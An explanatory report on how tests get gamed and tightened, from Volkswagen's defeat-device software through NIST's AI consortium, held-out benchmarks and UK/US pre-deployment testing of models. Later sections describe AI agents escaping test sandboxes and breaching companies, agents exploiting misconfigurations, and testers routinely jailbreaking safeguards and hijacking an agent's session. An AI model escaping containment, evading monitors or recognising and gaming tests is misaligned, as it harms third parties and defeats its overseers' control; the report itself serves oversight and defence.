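The comparison was well designed for its size. Engines usually emit more NOx when they start cold, but the road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts could not explain the excess. Car C showed that a diesel car could stay within the limit on ordinary roads. Thompson and colleagues rightly warned against drawing conclusions beyond the three cars, but the sample was large enough to show that two particular models behaved differently in a laboratory than on the road. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both high emitters as Volkswagens.

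The team submitted its report in May 2014. A voluntary recall followed in December, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the Californian regulator that they had used a defeat device. The US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company two weeks later. Volkswagen then admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the device. Transport & Environment's *Type Approval Authorities' EMIS hearings* (2016) puts the number in Europe at 8.5 million.

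### How a car recognises a test

The defeat device in this case was software. A modern diesel engine has a computer that controls the exhaust-cleaning equipment and already receives readings such as speed and temperature. Because a standard test has a fixed speed pattern, a narrow temperature range and a known length, software can check whether the readings match those of a test. If they do, it runs the cleaning equipment at full strength, and if they don't, it turns the equipment down. The official test can't reveal such a device because the car's emissions stay low for as long as the test lasts.

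Manufacturers benefit from turning the equipment down. Gieseke and Gerbrandy mention lower fuel consumption, cheaper parts and convenience for the owner. One common cleaning system, for example, uses a urea solution from a tank that someone has to refill.

Volkswagen's software was the clearest case, but the inquiry also described similar methods. Some cars reduced their exhaust cleaning outside a "thermal window", a range of temperatures close to the one in the official test. Others reduced it once they had run for roughly the length of the test. EU law bans defeat devices except where they are needed to protect the engine, and most carmakers said they relied on this exception. The inquiry thought the technology rarely justified the thermal windows. After the scandal, some companies widened the windows on existing equipment, which suggests that the narrow ones had not been necessary. In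 2017 the inquiry left it to investigators and courts to decide which of these methods were illegal.

European officials had several warnings. American regulators had found defeat devices in cars in 1995 and in lorries in 1998. The Joint Research Centre discussed the possible use of such devices in a 2013 report, and Commission officials described the Centre's findings on one diesel car as "a clear case of hard cycle beating". Nobody followed this up. The Commission later explained that it had no clear evidence, but the inquiry replied that evidence "cannot be found unless it is sought".

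Experts told the inquiry that the software was far too complex to inspect in advance. In January 2017 the Commission instead advised authorities to vary the standard test in ways carmakers could not predict.

### Bargaining over the road test

The EU was already working on a test that would be harder to recognise. In January 2011, according to the European Parliament, the Commission set up a working group on real driving emissions to design a road test with portable instruments like those used in California. Two months earlier, the Joint Research Centre had concluded that the method was robust enough. National officials did not approve the test until 28 October 2015, five weeks after the scandal broke.

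More than half of the working group's participants came from carmakers and related industries. The Commission needed them, partly because its own departments lacked the expertise. Gieseke and Gerbrandy report that the industry's representatives kept reopening questions the group had already settled. The group was open to others, but most national governments stayed away. The Commission also failed to keep complete minutes. The participants had evidence of the problem. When ICCT (2014) compared the road emissions of 15 diesel cars, all but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to this group.

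National governments, as well as industry, contributed to the delay. The working group could only draft the rules, which then needed a qualified majority in a committee of national officials. Six governments, including those of France, Italy and Spain, blocked a majority for the first part of the package. The inquiry accepted that the test was technically complicated, but not that this explained the whole delay.

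The hardest bargaining was over the conformity factor, the multiple of the legal limit that a car may emit in the road test. Some allowance makes sense because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The limit for NOx was 80 mg/km, and the Commission first proposed to allow 128 mg/km on the road, a factor of 1.6. Eleven governments opposed its more ambitious plans, and some of them took a different position in public. Officials settled on 2.1, or 168 mg/km, for new models from September 2017 and all new cars from September 2019. A factor of 1.5, or 120 mg/km, was to follow in 2020 and 2021.

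A car could therefore emit twice the legal limit and still pass the test the EU had introduced to enforce it. Measurement error does not justify such a large allowance. Independent testers had already found cars that emitted less than 1.5 times the limit, and some that emitted well below the limit. The European Court of Auditors nevertheless credits the road test with a significant reduction in diesel cars' NOx emissions, and thinks the 128 mg/km limit would have reduced them further.

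Paris, Brussels and Madrid took the Commission to court. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for the cities, EUbusiness reported, finding that the Commission could design a test but had no power to change the limits that lawmakers had set. An adviser to the higher court, the Court of Justice, agreed in June 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate*. But the higher court overturned the ruling in January 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains that the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to sue. The case therefore ended without a final decision on whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

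### New tests and new powers

Over roughly the same period, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC as the laboratory test. It was developed in the UN forum and designed to represent real driving better. It became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. Carmakers now have to pass both the WLTP and the road test.

Better tests did not fix weak enforcement. By March 2017, according to the inquiry, no EU country had fined a carmaker over the scandal or withdrawn a certificate, and the only recalls had been voluntary. The European Court of Auditors counted more than 10 million recalled cars by 2019, but the limited data suggested that the recalls had done little to reduce NOx.

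A regulation passed in 2018 addressed the weakness. It lets the Commission review the work of national authorities, test cars itself, suspend or withdraw approvals, and impose fines. Member states also have to test cars already on the road, and independent organisations may run their own tests. The new rules took effect on 1 September 2020, according to JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute. Carmakers now have less to gain from finding a lenient authority, because someone else may check the car later.

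The Court of Justice has also made it easier for environmental groups and car buyers to act. In November 2022 it ruled that environmental groups may contest a car's approval in court (Agence Europe, *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge*). In March 2023 it ruled that buyers have a right to compensation if an illegal defeat device has caused them damage (Agence Europe, *EU law protects special interests of purchaser of a motor vehicle*).

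The European Court of Auditors saw several ways the reforms could still fall short. Manufacturers may find new loopholes in the WLTP. The road test covers only a limited range of driving conditions, and a company could tune its cars to run clean only within that range. Independent testing is expensive, so there may not be much of it.

### How large the gap is now

Since 2021 new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records the fuel they use and the distance they travel. This lets regulators check the CO2 test without relying on volunteers. National authorities collect the readings at roadworthiness inspections, and manufacturers collect them from the cars, sometimes wirelessly (European Environment Agency, 2024), so manufacturers still handle much of the data.

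The Commission published its first results in March 2024. Among cars registered in 2021, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO2 on the road than their official WLTP values, and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* adds that the sample contained 617,194 cars, about 7% of those registered that year, and that the gap was half as wide as under the NEDC. The ICCT had predicted a similar result in 2015. Plug-in hybrids were the exception, with real emissions more than three times the official figure.

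The ICCT's later estimate from drivers' own records was lower, at 14%. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, objected in Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* that these records were "not fully representative" and that the fuel meters were the only official source. This was a reasonable point about the trend, since the meters had existed for only a short time, but it does not help the industry's case on the size of the gap, because the meters show a larger one.

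Under the NEDC, the gap between official and on-road emissions kept growing, so tougher targets mainly produced better test results. A steady gap of 20% would have been fairly harmless, because buyers could have added a fifth to the official figure and lawmakers could have set their targets accordingly. ICCT (2024) estimates that between 2009 and 2022 the official emissions of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars fell by 19.5%, after converting the newer results to the old scale, while emissions on the road fell by 5.8%. EU law now requires the Commission to develop a way to stop the gap from growing again. The ICCT thought there would be enough meter data to do this by 2027, but Euractiv reported that the data would probably not inform CO2 monitoring until 2030.

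## The consortium at the US standards institute, 2024 to 2026

On 31 October 2023, the Biden administration announced plans for a NIST consortium on AI testing as part of an executive order on AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched it on 8 February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It had more than 200 members and a long list of subjects, and no law depended on its work. This made it a looser arrangement than the European working group on road emissions, which had to design a single test that became mandatory for carmakers once officials approved it.

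### Who joined and on what terms

Organisations had 75 days to offer their help, and NIST received more than 600 letters. The consortium had more than 200 members by its launch. According to VentureBeat, they included leading American developers such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, but other kinds of organisation heavily outnumbered the developers. NIST collected statements from members including the oil company BP, the Cleveland Clinic, California's technology department and a company that provides mental health care for children. METR and Apollo Research also joined.

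Each member had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract through which a US federal laboratory works with outside organisations. Organisations that could not legally sign a CRADA could join under a separate agreement if NIST allowed it. VentureBeat reported that members also paid $1,000 a year. Even 280 members would bring in only $280,000 a year, which would fund little testing. Rumman Chowdhury, who had run an ethics team at Twitter, called the AI Safety Institute "an unfunded mandate". A group of senators had asked for $10 million to set up the institute, but the status of that request was unclear when the consortium launched.

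The consortium therefore depended on the expertise, products, data or models that its members contributed. VentureBeat listed nine work areas. Some were closely related to testing frontier models, such as benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, red-teaming methods, and the provision of testing environments. Others were much broader, including ways to authenticate digital content, AI workforce skills, and how people make sense of AI in different settings.

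Members could decide little. NIST chose who joined and warned applicants that it might not use what they submitted. Members could supply ideas, data and criticism, but NIST decided what to publish under its own name. The consortium also could not require OpenAI or any other developer to hand over an unreleased model. The institute had to negotiate that access separately with each developer.

NIST promised at the launch that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop looked for public records of its meetings and found none, so outsiders can judge the first two years only by the documents NIST released.

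### New aims and new names

The consortium dropped the word "safety" from its name almost a year after the institute did. The change resulted from the AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations that the Trump administration published in July 2025. Slides by NIST (2026) quote the passage in which the administration told the agency to convene the consortium and establish a "new measurement science" to find techniques and metrics that would "promote the development of AI".

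On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment that accepted the changes. NIST set up six task groups:

- The testing and validation group is writing a "zero draft", an early version of a standard.
- The evaluation methods group looks for gaps and open questions in how people test AI.
- The documentation group makes templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
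- The annotation group is building a tool kit for NIST's ARIA programme, to help assess the risks and impacts of AI.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. It wants intelligence analysts to be able to rely on language models.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST restarted from the earlier consortium, shares insights on testing in that area.

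Red teaming, content authentication and workforce skills were all on the 2024 list, but none of them now has its own group. The consortium also gained the task of promoting the use of American AI technology. That task is an awkward fit with testing, because a body that helps decide how to measure AI systems now has a stated interest in the success of some of them. This would matter more if the consortium certified products or set pass marks, but its task groups write methods and templates.

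Admission became continuous. MeriTalk reported that NIST would review applications about twice a year, starting in June 2026. Taking qualified applicants in the order they apply is simple, but it does not balance companies against universities or the public.

The consortium's name changed again after President Trump's order on the term "super intelligence". By October 2026 it was the NIST SI Consortium, according to ExecutiveGov, and had a Task Group 8 on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents.

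### What NIST published, and who wrote it

NIST and its AI centre produced the agency's main guidance on testing AI models, which appears in a numbered series, AI 800. The consortium's members visibly contributed to only the last three items in this table.

| Document or project | Who writes it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, on managing misuse risk | NIST | No final version known; second public draft, 2025 |
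| AI 800-2, on benchmark evaluation | CAISI | No final version known; first public draft, 2026 |
| AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmarks | NIST | Published February 2026 |
| AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems in use | NIST, with named authors | Published March 2026 |
| Zero draft on testing and validation | A consortium task group | In preparation |
| Chemical and biological security | A consortium task group | Restarted May 2026, with no document announced |
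| Practices for incidents during training and testing | NIST and two security agencies, with feedback from Task Group 8 | Version 1.0, October 2026 |

AI 800-1 covers how to manage the risk of misuse of models that people could use for good or harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a July 2026 paper on whether models help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, still cited the second public draft, from 2025. This suggests that NIST had not finished the document by then. It also shows that researchers use the draft as a reference, which is a modest form of adoption, but it doesn't show whether any developer follows it.

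AI 800-2 had some effect abroad while it was still a draft. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the international network of AI institutes and people from industry in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and gave the draft as an example. NIST was describing its own influence and may have overstated it, but a draft can clearly influence other testers before anyone formally adopts it.

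AI 800-3 deals with the narrower problem of what a benchmark score means. It separates two quantities that people often confuse (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and would give the same answers if asked again. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the estimate of its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy across the whole pool, has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 50% and 70%. Scores of 60% for one model and 64% for another are therefore very weak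 evidence of which is better at the subject.

NIST suggests using generalised linear mixed models to make such estimates. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a population and estimates them from the answers of several models. This can give a more precise account of the uncertainty and also show which questions are unusually hard. It works only if the analyst has specified the statistical model correctly. And if the benchmark's authors picked their questions because they were easy to mark, the calculation will generalise to other questions that are easy to mark.

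AI 800-4 is less directly about testing new models, since it covers AI systems already in use. It calls best practices, and even common terminology, for monitoring such systems "nascent" (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026).

The zero draft is members' best chance to write something that others will have to take seriously. NIST wants it to be as thorough as possible and to cover how to determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. The consortium will then submit it to the US standards process, which the private sector leads. Controlling the starting text gives members an advantage in negotiations, but the standards committee can rewrite the draft, and companies can ignore the finished standard unless a customer or a law requires it.

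### DualChem

The most concrete result on chemical risks was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026. It came from a much smaller arrangement than the consortium, a separate cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that the institute signed in February 2025 with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses.

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose the subject. Sehwag (2026) adds in *Introducing DualChem* that CAISSI and other government experts advised on the project's scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, then developed the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions cover ordinary laboratory work, such as designing a molecule or purifying a product. Scale calls them "dual-use" because the answers could be used for good or harm.

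The average model got about half the questions right. Scale also measured whether a model helps a person. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. If the questions were comparable, people with a model's help did about as well as the average model alone.

That is a substantial improvement, but Scale's announcement omits details needed to judge it, such as how many people took part and whether the unaided ones could search the web. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain, but the participants were not beginners, since a chemistry graduate already knows which parts of an answer to distrust.

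The other main finding was that models often recognised a question as potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer in most cases. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she told FedScoop, "We actually don't see this dependency."

Every question in the benchmark has a legitimate use, so answering one isn't necessarily a failure, and a model that refused all 600 would be useless to a chemistry student. It is more worrying that refusals had so little to do with the risk. Scale also asked models to rate how severe each scenario was, using examples that experts had labelled harmless or harmful, and the models' ratings matched the experts' only weakly. Training a model to refuse whatever it flags would therefore block many harmless requests and might still let some dangerous ones through. Sehwag concludes, reasonably, that refusals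 alone may not be enough.

Scale has an interest in the project's success. Fenkell said the company could "build this over and over again across any domains" the government cares about. He also said the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, which is the right division of work. But the arrangement took about 20 months to produce a benchmark for one subject, and it gives the government a test without requiring any developer to pass it.

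### A platform for tests on unseen data

DualChem is a held-out test on a single subject. Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, had already opened a general platform for held-out tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026.

To use the platform, an organisation submits an unpublished dataset and a task to NIST, and a developer submits a model. NIST runs the model on the data in an isolated environment, scores the answers and posts the scores on a public leaderboard with a measure of their uncertainty. The developer learns how its model compares with others, but never gets data that it could use for training. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the agency treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that isn't secret but officials have to protect.

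NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* presents the platform as the latest in a portfolio of evaluations. The best-known precedent is NIST's testing of face recognition software, which goes back to 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the error rates. Face recognition is easier to test in one respect, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, while a language model's answer may need an expert to mark it.

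AITE's first three tasks, which involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, avoid most of that difficulty. NIST (2026) launched the platform with results from a single model and plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) gave August 2026 as the start of the first evaluations and described the programme as focused on safety. This overstates the focus on safety, because NIST's stated purposes are to act as a neutral host, make use of data that owners don't want to publish, and measure the state of the art. Scores on the first tasks would only show how well a model analyses images.

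NIST also warns that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement. The platform's dependence on volunteers may cause more trouble as it grows. A developer that expects to come last on a public leaderboard has good reason to stay away, so the published ranking may make the industry as a whole look better than it is. NIST could partly correct for this by running models that anyone can download, and it intends to cover open-source models.

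The design would still improve on the old European emissions test, because a developer can prepare a model for unseen questions only by making it better at the subject.

### When a model under test gets out

Testing can also endanger people not involved in it. To find out whether an agent can break into a computer network, testers have to give it tools and let it try, often with some of its safeguards removed. They normally do this in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems, but in 2026 some models under test reached outside systems. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed a voluntary testing scheme weeks after rogue agents had breached companies.

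NIST had started work on AI incidents before the summer's breaches, so the October guidance was not simply a reaction to them. The Action Plan had told the agency to add AI to its existing advice on responding to incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) records that more than 400 people from government, industry and universities met on 14 May 2026 to discuss how to handle AI incidents.

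NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure) published that guidance on 16 October as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for AI tests.

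The agencies first had to define what they were trying to prevent. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break limits its operator set, explicitly or implicitly. If testers tell an agent to attack a practice server, but it finds a gap in the sandbox and attacks a real company instead, that is a control incident for the testers and a cybersecurity incident for the company. If a firewall had happened to stop the agent at the last moment, the testers would have had a "near-miss". An agent could also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting an outsider without permission.

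The definition leaves out cases where an attacker gives the agent its instructions, for example by hiding them in a web page. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition depends on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This distinction is sensible for studying how models behave but less convenient in an emergency, because testers may have to work out why the agent acted before they can classify the incident.

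Much of the advice applies ordinary computer security to AI agents. The agencies advise operators to give an agent only the access it needs, let it reach only approved network addresses, and send that traffic through a monitored gateway. Operators should also use single-use infrastructure where possible, restrict communication between agents so that they can't coordinate without permission, and tell each agent clearly what it may and may not do. But the agencies don't rely on agents to obey. They tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a sandbox has to be secure even when an agent looks for a way out.

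The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the later stages. To detect an escape, operators can plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. They should decide in advance when to shut an agent down, including when monitoring fails. After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the test environment for as long as investigators need them. Before restarting, they should check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies also recommend that outside auditors assess these controls.

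The three agencies wrote the document, and Task Group 8 gave feedback on it. "Feedback" could mean a few corrections or a good share of the ideas. The group may have been very new at the time, because MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* later described it as a group NIST still planned to convene. The document is meant for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. These organisations know most about how a sandbox fails, and they would also have to pay for stricter controls.

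The document's reporting practices are the closest it comes to a shared record of what goes wrong. Existing legal duties still apply, including any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA. The agencies also ask, but do not require, organisations to tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that one part may cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and another may cover harm that AI systems cause through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A common severity scale is also yet to be developed. For now the agencies advise each organisation to set up its own severity scoring, so two companies could score the same escape very differently.

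## Voluntary testing agreements between AI developers and the British and American institutes

NIST's consortium could not require developers to hand over unreleased models, so governments had to ask them directly. After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government announced that it and its allies would test leading models before release, but the companies had committed to much less in the text they accepted.

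### What the companies accepted at Bletchley

Representatives of ten countries and the European Union attended the session on testing, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants acknowledged that models should be tested for harmful capabilities both before and after deployment. But no company promised to give a government access to a model, and the statement sets no date, form or length for such access.

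Under the same text, each government would work with others where appropriate to ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in its country. Britain could therefore expect to test the models of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But most of the leading developers were American, and Britain had no obvious claim to test Meta's or OpenAI's models.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, used firmer terms than the text, announcing a "landmark agreement" to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's privileged access to their models. The government's press release was closer to the text, describing governments as having a role in seeing that external testing occurs.

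According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and got each of them to agree to give British officials access to new models before release. When he announced the deal in June, the wording had changed to "early or priority access", and his staff were still working out what that meant. Under that wording, a company could arguably keep its promise by giving testers access shortly after the public release.

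British officials first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then want them too. It soon became clear that the British tests would work through a chat interface, and officials privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

Tests through a chat interface ran on the companies' own servers, where employees could watch them and perhaps adjust a model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, for example, because a model that can plan experiments with one can do so with the other.

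### The April 2024 press reports

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the British institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story and the companies' answers in its newsletter. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules. Others at the companies worried that trade secrets could leak and that testing could delay releases.

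The newsletter concluded that AI companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. Some readers replied that they had never seen a good source for the commitment, and the newsletter revised its account to describe the evidence more clearly. These readers were right about Bletchley, since the published statement contains no promise that the companies could have broken. But TIME's later account of the Downing Street meeting suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic did break a private promise, or at least its spirit. The case against Meta is weaker, because TIME does not mention it among the companies at that meeting.

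The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* also said that three of the four major developers had withheld access. Both relied on the press reports, so they are not independent confirmation.

### The agreements that followed

Access improved within months. In June 2024 the British institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, infers that the institute's access was as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. This inference rests only on Anthropic's silence. The post also raises a reasonable wider concern that users have far more time than such testers to coax dangerous behaviour out of a model.

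The American institute signed its own memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the American institute planned to work closely with the British one to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

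| Announced | Public body | Developers | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | British task force that became the institute | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | "Early or priority access" for research and safety |
| August 2024 | American institute | OpenAI, Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research on testing and on reducing risks |
| May 2026 | American institute (CAISI) | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Tests before and after release; developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
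| May 2026 | British institute | Microsoft | Work on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience |

The terms for May 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) and the AI Security Institute. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the British institute also has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta is on neither country's list.

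These descriptions leave out most of what determines how good a test can be. NIST's 2024 announcement did not explain what makes a model "major", how many days before release the testers get it, whether they may see anything beyond its answers, or who decides what to publish. CAISI has since renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports, and without both versions outsiders can't tell whether the testers gained or lost by it. (The testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is a separate arrangement.)

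### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first detailed public evidence of what the agreements produced came from tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes tested the model and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before its release on 22 October 2024. They published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Their technical report describes the methods but gives the length of testing only as "a limited period of access" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

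Staff first ran the model on practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting its performance. They then corrected the prompts and software, ran the full tests and reviewed the outcome. Real users have time to learn how to get the best out of a model, so a test without the practice round would understate what the model can do.

The institutes advised each other on methods, but each ran its own tests. To measure hacking skills, the American institute used 40 public challenges from the Cybench benchmark. The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately. Experts rated the British challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years' experience in the field. Both institutes counted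 a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

The institutes compared the upgraded model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The differences in hacking ability were tiny. The upgraded model solved five of the British institute's 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%), and the best comparison model solved four (29%). On Cybench, the upgraded model solved one fewer challenge than the best comparison model.

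In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Human experts did clearly better than the model in three of the five areas tested. The model roughly matched them at reading tables, and it slightly outscored them on DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialised software. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

The tests showed most clearly that testers could get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Publicly known jailbreaks worked in most of the American tests. The British institute, which also used private ones, found that attackers could routinely get round the safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that earlier research had found the same weakness in other systems.

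The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had tuned their software mainly for Anthropic's models, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined user who spent more might get better results from the model.

They added that they had tested a "pre-deployment version" and that an updated one might behave differently. That May, the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which an institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another. That probably didn't happen here, because the model's name in the technical report is the one under which Anthropic offered it to customers.

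### The joint test of o1

The institutes tested a version of OpenAI's o1 that differed from the public one. OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results 13 days later. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state in their technical report that their version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers added simple ways for it to recover from errors and ran the full tests. Some faults remained, so they fixed what they could and ran everything again. They still thought that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. They again did not say how long they had access.

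This time the tests covered hacking, biology and software development but not safeguards. The institutes gave no reason, though attacking incomplete safeguards would have revealed little about the product. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* mentions help on hacking from specialists at the NSA and CISA, and on biology from specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. The institutes compared o1 with the same models as before, plus the upgraded Claude.

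| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert hacking tasks (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
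| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

o1's one clear advance was in cryptography. It solved every Cybench challenge that any comparison model solved, and three cryptography challenges that none of them did. This is better evidence than the percentages alone, because all the models attempted the same challenges. On the other tests o1 was level with the best comparison model or behind it.

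The two reports are not fully consistent. The upgraded Claude was the model under test in November and a comparison model in December, so its scores should have stayed about the same. Its Cybench score rose by only one challenge, but its score on the British apprentice tasks went from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13. On the American machine-learning test it scored 57% in November, yet no comparison model scored above 49% in December. The institutes may have changed the tasks or the software around the models. The o1 report also contains an error. A summary gives o1's apprentice score as 46%, while the detailed results give 36%, which no whole number of tasks out of 13 would produce.

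Most of these differences are small, but a minister who compared scores from the two reports could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model was more dangerous. The same two institutes ran both sets of tests, a month apart, and had agreed in April 2024 to build what the AI Security Institute calls an "interoperable" capability. The reports show that the institutes cooperated closely but did not yet have a shared protocol.

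Both developers acknowledged the tests when they released their models. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions them in a sentence. OpenAI's safety document for o1 does the same and omits the results.

### Work on safeguards, and the tests of 2026

In 2025 the institutes worked more closely with developers on safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of the work that September. The American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. By combining them with another attack, its testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully protected, and redesigned part of its safeguards after one jailbreak got through. Companies are more likely to publicise flaws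 they have fixed, but these accounts are still the best evidence that voluntary testing has changed products.

By May 2026 the British institute had about 100 employees and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute also published a test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models it had seen in that field.

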